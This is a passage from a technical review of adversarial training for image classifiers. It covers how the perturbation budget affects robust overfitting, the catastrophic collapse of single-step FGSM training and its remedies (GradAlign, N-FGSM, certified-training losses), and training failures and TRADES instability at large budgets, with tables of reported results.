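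In the full sweep by Wang and colleagues, overfitting peaks at a budget of 10/255, but in their other sweep, raising the budget from 8/255 to 10/255 after the learning-rate cut shrinks the fall from 7.45 points to 6.00 points. The experiments differ in when the larger budget begins and in their use of weight averaging. They may also differ in the test budget, which the paper does not state for the full sweep. The position of the peak is therefore uncertain, and results from the two kinds of sweep should not be combined into a single curve.

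### More attack steps at larger budgets

The full sweep also changed the number of attack steps, using PGD-10 at the standard budget of 8/255 and PGD-25 at the largest budget, 20/255. In their later experiment, Wang and colleagues used a fixed step size of 2/255 and increased the number of steps roughly in proportion to the budget. This was practical because ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255. At that budget, a pixel starting from its clean value could reach the edge only by moving in the same direction every time. Adding steps leaves room for reversals, but the budget and the thoroughness of the search then change together. Yu and colleagues (2023) also needed more attack steps at larger budgets.

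If better attacks generally reduce overfitting, the extra attack steps could produce part of the decline beyond 10/255. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) reports a smaller drop in robustness when the training attack is PGD than when it is FGSM. However, FGSM training is also prone to catastrophic overfitting, a separate problem that can make its drop look larger.

The sweep by Wei and colleagues is more informative here because it used ten steps at every budget, each a quarter of the budget long. The fall still shrank from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255, so it can shrink in percentage points even when the number of steps does not grow with the budget. However, their method has the reverse problem, because the attack may get less close to the highest available loss as the budget grows. Each step is 4/255 at the 16/255 budget, twice as long as at 8/255, and the linear approximation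 behind each step becomes less accurate over longer distances. Separating the two effects would require comparing each training attack with a much more thorough one at the same budget, and adjusting the steps until the remaining gap was similar across budgets.

### A small fall may mean a poor fit

A network has to fit its training images closely before it can overfit them, and large networks can do this at 8/255. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images. The smaller ResNet-18 used by Wang and colleagues reached 94.67% after 1,000 epochs.

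A larger budget makes the training images harder to fit, which Yu and colleagues (2023) use to explain why robust overfitting declines at very large budgets. In their account, as the budget rises from zero, the attack can disrupt more of the patterns that predict the label, and more patterns appear robust on the training images but are not robust on the test images. Learning these patterns causes robust overfitting. At very large budgets, the network makes limited progress even on the training images, so the gap between training and test performance narrows and fewer of these patterns emerge.

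On this account, a small fall in robust accuracy at a very large budget could mean that the network has learned little. Strong weight penalties at 8/255 also prevent the fall by limiting what the network learns. A network that always gives the same answer would show no robust overfitting. The fall therefore needs to be read alongside the best robust accuracy, the clean accuracy and, ideally, robust accuracy on the training images.

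Raising the budget after the learning-rate cut gives mixed results. Raising it to 16/255 preserved useful robustness, with the final network scoring 54.27% under PGD-20 at the standard test budget, compared with 47.60% when the training budget stayed at 8/255. But clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 83.50% to 69.51%, and the best robust accuracy barely changed. When Wang and colleagues added larger budgets to a method that already suppressed robust overfitting, both clean and robust accuracy fell, which they attributed to underfitting.

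Results across network sizes also support the idea that fit matters. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) holds the budget at 8/255 and varies the width of a 34-layer Wide ResNet. Robust overfitting is absent at a width factor of 1 and present at 7. A budget can thus be too demanding for a small network to overfit but not for a larger one. The peak near 10/255 probably depends on the network and dataset, and robust overfitting might peak at a larger budget in a larger network.

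*Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) finds a similar curve in one part of the test error of adversarially trained networks, the variance. Variance reflects how much networks trained on different samples of data differ from one another. The other part is bias, the error that remains after averaging over those networks. As the training budget grows, bias rises steadily, while variance rises and then falls, peaking near the budget at which the network can no longer fit its whole training set. The study uses this pattern to reject explanations that predict a steady rise in variance. The pattern shows that sensitivity to the particular training images can peak at an intermediate budget, but it does not directly explain a decline during one training run, because variance compares networks trained on different samples.

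### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues explain the curve through features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help a network rule out other classes, but they also raise the score of a wrong class. Late in training, the network can lower its training loss further by relying less on them, which makes it less robust on test images.

They tested this by measuring how much different classes' scores relied on the same features. For each class, they averaged each last-layer feature's contribution to the score over attacked test images. They then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of classes and summed the positive values. A higher total means the network relies more on shared features.

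| Training budget | After 10 epochs | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Fall from best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 16.6 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

At larger budgets, the network develops less reliance on shared features, so less of that reliance can be lost. At a budget of 2/255, the best and final checkpoints did not differ significantly.

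A small mathematical model shows why the budget could have this effect. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one feature in common with each other class. When a feature is present, its value has mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma). A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the exclusive features and w₂ to the shared ones, and a penalty of size λ (lambda) limits both weights. Training against the worst alteration within a budget ε, for ε below μ/2, gives

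w₁ = (μ − 2ε) / λ

w₂ = (μ − 2ε − σ/√π) / λ, or 0 if this is negative

The term 2ε appears because the attack can lower a feature that supports the correct class by ε and raise one that supports a rival by the same amount. Shared features incur an extra penalty of σ/√π because they also support rival classes, and the loss depends on the higher-scoring rival. The classifier therefore drops the shared features once ε reaches half of μ − σ/√π, while it still uses the exclusive ones. For example, with μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the exclusive weight from 0.60 to 0.20 and the shared weight from 0.32 to 0.

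The formulas describe only the end of training, so they fit the rising half of the curve better than the falling half. To explain why overfitting shrinks at larger budgets, Wei and colleagues add that a large budget prevents the network from learning many shared features in the first place. Their measurements agree with this, although the three networks differ much less after ten epochs than at their best checkpoints. The same pattern could arise if large budgets hindered all learning, in which case the loss of shared features would accompany robust overfitting without causing it.

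## Why does training with a single-step attack suddenly collapse?

Training against FGSM can work for many epochs and then fail within one, which is called catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a typical case with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues failed against PGD in the same way.

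The collapse doesn't show up in clean accuracy either. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at 8/255, and these ended with 0.0% robust accuracy but 86.4% clean accuracy. Networks trained with PGD-10 in the same setup reached only 80.7% clean accuracy.

### How one long step misses the peak

FGSM uses only the gradient g at the clean image, so its full-budget step is sure to find the maximum only if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. If the loss curves, a better approximation needs a second-order term:

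L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here gᵀδ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. FGSM maximises gᵀδ and ignores the last term. Doubling the budget doubles gᵀδ but quadruples the last term, so FGSM becomes less reliable as the budget grows.

FGSM training measures the loss only at the end of the step, so a weight update can reduce the training loss in two ways. It can lower the loss throughout the box, which makes the network more robust, or it can bend the loss surface so that the loss rises from the clean image, peaks inside the box and falls again before the step ends.

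For example, suppose an attack may change a single pixel by up to 8/255, and let δ be the change in units of 1/255. Before the collapse, the loss is 0.40 + 0.03δ. After it, the loss is 2 − 0.1(δ − 4)², but never less than 0.1. With two classes, the network is correct when the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Change to the pixel (δ) | Loss before the collapse | Loss after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
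| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The loss rises at δ = 0 in both columns, so FGSM moves to δ = 8 both times. Before the collapse, this is the true maximum, with a loss of 0.64. After the collapse, FGSM steps over the peak to a point where the loss is only 0.40 and the network classifies the input correctly. PGD with steps of 2/255 instead moves from 0 to 2 and then to 4, where it stops because the slope is zero. The loss there is 2.00, and the network misclassifies the input.

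The FGSM training loss has fallen from 0.64 to 0.40, while the worst loss in the box has more than tripled. Later updates also use only the loss at δ = 8, so training does not directly lower the peak. This fits the observation that collapsed networks rarely recover on their own.

The loss has the same shape in measurements on real networks. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, plotted the loss during a collapse and found that it was highest in the middle of the budget. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that after a collapse, a shortened FGSM step fooled the network more effectively than a full one.

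Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the loss bends using gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point in its box. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in the box and is near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. In their ResNet-18, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been solving the inner problem well.

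The collapse is a form of gradient masking, in which a network resists some gradient-based attacks only because its gradients are a poor guide to high-loss inputs. Masking can occur when gradients vanish, a problem Croce and Hein fixed in one network by rescaling its output scores. After catastrophic overfitting, however, the gradients are very large, and de Jorge and colleagues measured an increase of several orders of magnitude. FGSM fails to find high-loss inputs because these gradients change direction over a short distance. PGD can still succeed because it recomputes the gradient after each short step.

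### Where the bending begins

The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a perturbation limit of 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which amplifies pixel-level noise. Tiny changes to the image then switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

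They also explain that FGSM training works at first because gradient alignment starts high under the usual random initial weights, at 0.85 in their ResNet-18, which makes a single step a good attack.

Some training images are more likely to cause collapse than others. Huang and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average length of their loss gradients, then provoked a collapse by increasing the attack's step size to 14/255. The loss surface became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest gradients. In separate runs on subsets of the data, training collapsed at smaller step sizes when the subset contained large-gradient images than when it contained small-gradient ones.

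*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could explain why the collapse is sudden. Once the decision boundary is slightly distorted, the attack produces some altered images that fail to mislead the classifier. Training on these images distorts the boundary further, so the attack produces more of them. Lin reports that suppressing these images prevents the collapse, which suggests that they help cause it. Lin also attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", ways of resisting the training attack without becoming robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training.

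### Telling it apart from robust overfitting

One can distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting by running a stronger attack than the training attack, such as PGD, on the training images at the same budget. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD causes errors on nearly all of them, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli include this distinction in their definition of catastrophic overfitting, which requires accuracy to rise suddenly under the weaker attack and fall suddenly under the stronger one, on both training and test data.

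Robust overfitting can occur without a collapse, as it did in the FGSM run of Rice and colleagues. De Jorge and colleagues used a single-step method that resists the collapse to train a network on the long schedule from the robust-overfitting experiments. The network's robust accuracy fell from 48.5% at the best checkpoint to 36.6% at the end. They found no sudden drop to zero anywhere in the training history, so the network had not collapsed and then partly recovered.

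### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong, Rice and Kolter gave catastrophic overfitting its name in 2020 and proposed a cheap remedy. Their method starts FGSM from a random point η (eta) in the box, takes one step of size α and clips the result to the budget:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)), from −ε to +ε )

"Fast is better than free: Revisiting adversarial training" recommends a step size of α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 for a budget of ε = 8/255. It suggests that random starts help by making the altered images more diverse, since plain FGSM only reaches the corners of the l-infinity box around each image.

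Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD-10 and moving every altered image to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10, so training does not need points inside the box. They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the alteration on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. If a pixel starts at −5/255, for instance, a step of 10/255 takes it only to +5/255. With d pixel values, the average squared length is

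E‖δ‖² = d · ( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

For α = 1.25ε, the expected squared length of the perturbation is 0.79dε². At a budget of 8/255, that is the same length as moving every pixel by about 7.1/255. If length explains the benefit of the random start, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work equally well. In a test with early stopping, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with a full step of 8/255.

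Random starts let FGSM training tolerate larger perturbations, but they don't prevent collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255, while random-start FGSM worked up to 9/255 and fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Stopping training before the collapse preserves some robustness but leaves the network undertrained. With early stopping at 16/255, random-start FGSM reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

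### Penalising changes in the gradient

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, a penalty on the bending itself:

Ω = E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Training minimises the FGSM loss plus λΩ, where η is again a random point in the box and λ weights the penalty. Ω is zero when both gradients point the same way and about one when they are perpendicular. Ω depends only on direction, so the network cannot reduce it just by shrinking its gradients.

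With this penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, nor at 24/255 or 32/255. However, the penalty is a function of the gradient, so minimising it requires differentiating through the gradient, and training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

The penalty sometimes also needs retuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, but de Jorge and colleagues found that the default λ of 0.2 failed at 8/255 on their long schedule and raised it to 0.632. With a Wide ResNet on SVHN, they found no competitive setting at 6/255 or above, because some or all runs gave nearly the same answer for every image. Even so, *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses λ = 0.2 for all architectures and datasets.

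### Stronger noise without clipping

Noise-FGSM (N-FGSM), the method of de Jorge and colleagues, is as cheap as plain FGSM. It adds random noise η of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes an FGSM step of size ε from the noisy image and does not clip the result to the budget:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y))

They treat the noise as a change to the training image rather than part of the attack, so the altered image may lie outside the original box. Clipping it back would undo part of the FGSM step and make the perturbation more like pure noise. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already found that removing the clipping from random-start FGSM raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.57% to 47.56% and extended its working range to 11/255.

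N-FGSM is also evidence against the idea that short perturbations prevent the collapse. The average squared length of its perturbations is (7/3)dε², which at ε = 8/255 corresponds to moving every pixel by about 12.2/255. These perturbations are longer than plain FGSM's, yet N-FGSM doesn't collapse at that ε. Length alone doesn't explain its success either, because training with longer FGSM steps and no noise still collapsed. Larger steps needed more noise. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

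De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth, and in their plots, N-FGSM networks have loss surfaces about as smooth as GradAlign's. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's output scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment and kept only the noise on the image, which also prevented the collapse.

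Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM had 44.4% robust accuracy and GradAlign had 44.1%, so their robustness does not come from PGD failing to find adversarial examples.

### A separate step size for each image

Shortening every step makes the attack weaker on images that pose no risk. Huang and colleagues instead set the step size for each image i from a running average vᵢ of its squared gradient length:

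αᵢ = γ / (c + √vᵢ)

Here γ (gamma) sets the overall scale, and c prevents very large steps. Images with large gradients receive short steps because they tend to cause the collapse. The method needs almost no extra computation because the attack already computes these gradients. In a test with a Wide ResNet, the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed step of 8/255 used for comparison, and the network did not collapse.

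### Certified-training losses

An attack can miss a peak, but an upper bound on the loss over the whole box cannot. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such a bound by tracking the lowest and highest values that each unit could take, layer by layer. Certified training uses bounds like this to produce networks whose robustness a proof can confirm. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether they could also prevent catastrophic overfitting. They combined the attack loss with the IBP loss in two ways, where a (written α in the paper) is between 0 and 1:

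MTL-IBP: (1 − a) · L_attack + a · L_IBP

Exp-IBP: L_attack^(1 − a) · L_IBP^a

They also proposed a penalty called ForwAbs, which estimates how far the bounds spread by passing the box's width through the network with every weight replaced by its absolute value. This takes one extra pass through the network, whereas the IBP bounds take about two.

All three methods prevented the collapse of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and at 24/255, where plain FGSM had no robustness left by the third epoch. At 8/255, Exp-IBP worked only with very tight bounds and gave lower robust accuracy than the other two methods, but at 24/255 it did better than both. When De Palma and colleagues combined these losses with N-FGSM at 24/255, they got higher robust accuracy than PGD-5 training, and each epoch took less time.

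You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use a different kind of bound, which limits the loss only at the altered image that the attack found. With f now standing for the vector of output scores before conversion to probabilities, their training loss is

L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))ᵀ ∇L(f(x)) + ¼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The formula penalises changes in the scores between the clean and altered images. You and Lee report higher robustness and smoother loss surfaces when they add it to existing fast methods. But the formula alone cannot rule out a peak in the loss partway through the step, because both penalty terms are zero whenever the scores at the end of the step match the clean scores.

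### The budgets at which each method fails

De Jorge and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and tested each network at its training budget, using PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. The comparison includes four other fast methods:

- Free training reuses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update.
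- Step search tries several points along the random-start FGSM step.
- MultiGrad computes gradients at three random points.
- ZeroGrad ignores the smallest gradient entries.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
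| Random-start FGSM | 54.87 | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free training | 53.18 | 46.03 | 39.87 | 22.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Step search | 48.95 | 33.01 | 24.43 | 13.11 | 5.86 | 1.88 |
| MultiGrad | 56.02 | 47.29 | 40.11 | 33.87 | 9.55 | 16.35 |
| ZeroGrad | 56.14 | 47.08 | 37.58 | 27.41 | 21.29 | 13.06 |
| GradAlign | 56.27 | 48.14 | 40.75 | 34.51 | 30.36 | 26.64 |
| N-FGSM | 56.62 | 48.12 | 41.56 | 36.43 | 32.11 | 27.67 |
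| PGD-2 | 57.39 | 49.58 | 43.30 | 38.13 | 22.89 | 9.60 |
| PGD-10 | 58.85 | 51.33 | 45.02 | 39.93 | 36.02 | 32.22 |

At budgets up to 6/255, most methods are within about four points of one another. At larger budgets, N-FGSM and GradAlign are the only single-step methods that stay close to PGD-10, though N-FGSM trails it by 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 points at 16/255. ZeroGrad avoids a sudden collapse but loses much more robustness.

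The budget at which training collapses also depends on the dataset. The next table uses the same network and gives the smallest tested budget at which some or all runs collapsed.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 6/255 | 4/255 |
| Random-start FGSM | 10/255 | 8/255 | 6/255 |
| Free training | 12/255 | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| MultiGrad | 14/255 | 12/255 | 6/255 |
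| PGD-2 | 14/255 | 14/255 | 8/255 |
| GradAlign, N-FGSM and PGD-10 | none up to 16/255 | none up to 16/255 | none up to 12/255 |

N-FGSM needed stronger noise than usual on SVHN at 12/255, and a Wide ResNet needed further adjustments at the largest budgets. De Jorge and colleagues saw no collapse on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 or 24/255, but robust accuracy at 24/255 was only 15.3%. De Palma and colleagues consider N-FGSM prone to collapse at large budgets and report widely varying results.

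Whether training collapses also depends on the architecture. Plain FGSM worked at 8/255 with VGG-16, an older network design, while random-start FGSM failed at that budget with a Wide ResNet. On ImageNet at 6/255, the two main studies disagree. De Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM collapse to 0.08% while random-start FGSM kept 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw random-start FGSM collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, though they considered repeated runs too computationally demanding.

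Training with a two-step attack can also collapse. On CIFAR-10, PGD-2 averaged 22.89% at 14/255 with a standard deviation of 15.26 points, which indicates that only some runs collapsed. Each PGD-2 step is half the budget, or 7/255 here, which is close to the step length at which plain FGSM starts to fail. The same holds on SVHN, where PGD-2 fails at 8/255 with steps of 4/255 and FGSM fails at 4/255. The match is weaker on CIFAR-100, but the results suggest that a second step helps partly by making each step shorter. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 prevented its collapse on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. The comparison included no three-step attack, so it does not show whether a third step would prevent collapse at these budgets.

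## Why does training become unstable or fail at large budgets?

A large budget can stop the network from learning, even with a multi-step training attack. Accuracy stays low even on the altered images used for training, unlike in robust overfitting or a single-step collapse, and the network may give the same answer for every image.

### When a constant prediction has the lowest loss

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the budget changes the loss as a function of the weights. A model with one input, x = 1, and one weight, w, can show this effect. Its loss is ln(1 + e^(−wx)), so a positive weight gives the right answer. An attack may change x by up to the budget ε. The table, adapted from one of their examples, gives the highest loss an attack can cause within each budget.

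| Weight w | No attack | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Slope just below w = 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Slope just above w = 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

With a budget of 0.6, raising the weight above zero still lowers the loss, but more slowly than without an attack. With a budget of 1.2, the attack can reverse the input's sign by moving it from 1 to −0.2, so any nonzero weight gives a higher loss than w = 0. The best model then gives each class a probability of one half, whatever the input.

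Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers with K classes. Above some budget, setting all the weights to zero gives the lowest worst-case loss, which is ln K. For example, if the budget is at least as large as the brightest pixel value, the attack can turn the image black. A linear classifier without constant terms then gives every class the same score, so its worst-case loss is at least ln K.

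The proof does not extend to deep networks, but their predictions are nearly constant when training starts. At random weights, the average loss on CIFAR-10 was between 2.303 and 2.307, very close to ln 10, the loss from always giving the ten classes equal probability. During the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, so the weights moved more slowly and the network took longer to move away from a constant prediction.

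Some networks get permanently stuck during training because a whole layer dies. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A layer is dead if all its units output zero for every training image. Later layers then receive no information about the image, and earlier layers receive no gradient. Adversarial training favours inactive units because an attack cannot change their output. According to Liu and colleagues, whole layers usually die in narrow networks trained with large budgets.

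### Abrupt changes in the weight gradient

In the one-weight example, the slope jumps at w = 0 by exactly the size of the budget. The worst input is 1 + ε for weights just below zero and 1 − ε for weights just above it, so a tiny change in the weight across zero moves the attack from one end of its range to the other.

The same can happen in a deep network. Let L_ε(θ) be the average worst-case loss within budget ε. Suppose that, on a fixed loss without an attack, the weight gradient changes by at most A per unit of change in the weights and by at most B per unit of change in the image. Then

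‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

The first term covers the move from θ₁ to θ₂ with the altered image held fixed, and the second covers the switch to a new worst image. Both altered images lie in the same box, so each pixel differs between them by at most 2ε. The second term does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ get closer, so even a small update can change the gradient by up to 2εB. ReLU networks are not smooth enough for this version of the bound, but a version with extra constants keeps the 2εB term.

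The bound describes the worst case, so Liu and colleagues also checked whether the altered images change abruptly when the weights move slightly. They moved the weights of trained networks a short distance in two opposite directions and compared the PGD perturbations at the two points. Along a random direction, the perturbations stayed nearly the same. Along the direction in which the loss curves most, they became much less similar, and robust error rose sharply. On CIFAR-10, this curvature increased as the budget grew from 0 to 8/255.

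Large budgets also kept the network from settling at the end of training. Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training and larger with each increase in budget. A second theorem limits how often, over a long run, the gradient can be longer than γεB, where γ (gamma) is a chosen multiple. The paper gives the limit as 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), but the last step of its proof yields 4/(γ − 2)², a weaker limit that is informative only when γ is above 4. Both versions allow large gradients at large budgets but don't prove that they occur, so the measurements are better evidence.

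### Raising the budget gradually

A small budget early in training lets the network leave the region of constant predictions before the task becomes hard. The linear schedule of Liu and colleagues sets the budget at epoch d of D to

ε(d) = min( ε_target, ε_max · d/D )

On CIFAR-10, the target was 8/255 and ε_max was 16/255, so the linear schedule reached the target budget halfway through training. A second schedule followed a cosine curve. The table compares the linear schedule with a constant budget, with the reported error rates converted to accuracies.

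| Network and budget | Schedule | Clean accuracy (%) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | Auto-PGD, DLR loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | constant | 98.44 | 84.82 | 85.30 |
| LeNet, MNIST, 0.4 | linear | 98.94 | 86.09 | 86.83 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | constant | 71.75 | 41.82 | 41.35 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | linear | 76.44 | 42.26 | 41.61 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | constant | 81.38 | 42.74 | 43.40 |
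| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | linear | 81.45 | 44.31 | 44.55 |

The gains in robust accuracy are modest, at 0.3 to 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues write that both schedules beat a constant budget in every case, but on VGG under the DLR loss the cosine schedule scored slightly lower than the constant budget, at 41.12%. The CIFAR-10 results come from the final networks after 200 epochs, so some of the gain could reflect less robust overfitting. A network on the rising schedule spends half as long at the full budget as one trained at a constant budget.

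The schedule matters more when training with a constant budget fails. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, the two narrowest LeNet networks did not learn when the budget was constant but reached competitive accuracy with either schedule. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not always prevent failure.

Another option is to train at a small budget first and use those weights to start training at a larger one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), the training loss did not fall at large budgets, and changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings made little difference. Starting from a CIFAR-10 network already trained at 8/255 made training possible at 16/255 and 32/255. Starting from a network trained only on clean images did not help.

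Training from random weights can still succeed at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues trained successfully with PGD-10 at this budget. In the 2026 comparison in *SORA*, N-FGSM reached 29.23% robust accuracy under PGD-10, while the single-step collapse reduced MultiGrad's to 0%. N-FGSM's clean accuracy, however, fell from 87.40% at 4/255 to 61.20% at 16/255.

Recent results on gradual budgets are mixed. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) studies networks pretrained on clean images and then adversarially fine-tuned on a new task. Larger budgets delayed adaptation to the new task, and longer delays went with worse results. The proposed remedy is again to increase the budget gradually. For Swin transformers, which process an image in patches, AutoAttack gave results close to Auto-PGD's at 4/255 and 8/255, so the robustness measured there probably doesn't come from a weakness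 in Auto-PGD.

By contrast, *FrameShield* (2025), which trains a detector of unusual events in video, found no significant gain from raising the budget linearly from 0.1/255 to 2/255. With a fixed budget, training was already unstable at 1/255 and 2/255, and clean performance was poor. Evidently, a budget that is small for CIFAR-10 can be too large for other data.

### Random labels

Training may fail at a large budget because the network is too small for the task or because training cannot find a solution that exists. To separate these possibilities, Dong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Such labels are unrelated to the images, so the network has to memorise every image together with the box around it. They trained with TRADES (β = 6) and a ten-step attack, using the same Wide ResNet that had fitted the true labels at 8/255.

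| Budget | Labels | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | random | fits the training data | – |
| 8/255 | true | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 8/255 | random | fails | nearly 100% |
| 16/255 | random | fails | fits the training data |
| 32/255 | true or random | well-fitted network not reached | well-fitted network not reached |
| 64/255 | true | fails | about 50% |

The percentages are accuracies on the training images. TRADES fits random labels at 8/255, so the network is large enough, and the failure of PGD training must come from the optimisation. PGD training already failed on random labels at 2/255, and larger networks, other optimisers, different learning rates and a single-step attack did not prevent the failure. The same difference between PGD training and TRADES appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN and with two other architectures, although TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN.

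Dong and colleagues measured gradient instability in two ways. First, they shifted the initial weights slightly in a random direction, reran the attack and measured how much the weight gradient changed. With PGD training, the gradient changed abruptly even for very small shifts, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed smoothly. Second, they compared the gradients for the same images in successive epochs. With PGD training, these gradients pointed in less similar directions, so successive updates were more likely to undo each other.

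They explain the jumps with the 2εB term, for which they give a slightly more general proof. That term alone cannot explain why TRADES succeeds, because TRADES also trains on worst-case images within the same budget. The difference is that a network trained with TRADES memorises the clean images first, because the gradient of the TRADES penalty is initially much smaller than that of its clean loss. In the first 25 epochs, the network's clean accuracy rose while its robust accuracy did not.

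To test this account, they added a clean loss to PGD training:

(1 − γ) · L(clean image) + γ · L(altered image)

When γ, here a weight between the two losses, was raised gradually from 0 to 1, PGD training fitted the random labels. This result is stronger evidence than the gradient measurements because the experiment changes the suspected cause. The schedule starts close to ordinary training, as a rising budget does.

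Random labels are an extreme case, but PGD training also failed when 80% of the labels were random. With true labels, it did not fail in the same way until the budget reached 64/255. The gradient is also unstable at ordinary budgets, but consistent labels usually give the updates enough of a common direction to overcome this.

### TRADES runs that only appear robust

TRADES can become unstable later in training, in a way that PGD does not detect. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks at 8/255 and found large differences between runs that differed only in their random seed. On CIFAR-100 with β = 3, one run scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another scored 28.72% under PGD-10 but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, so choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have selected the less robust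 network.

A run counted as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Penalty weight β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

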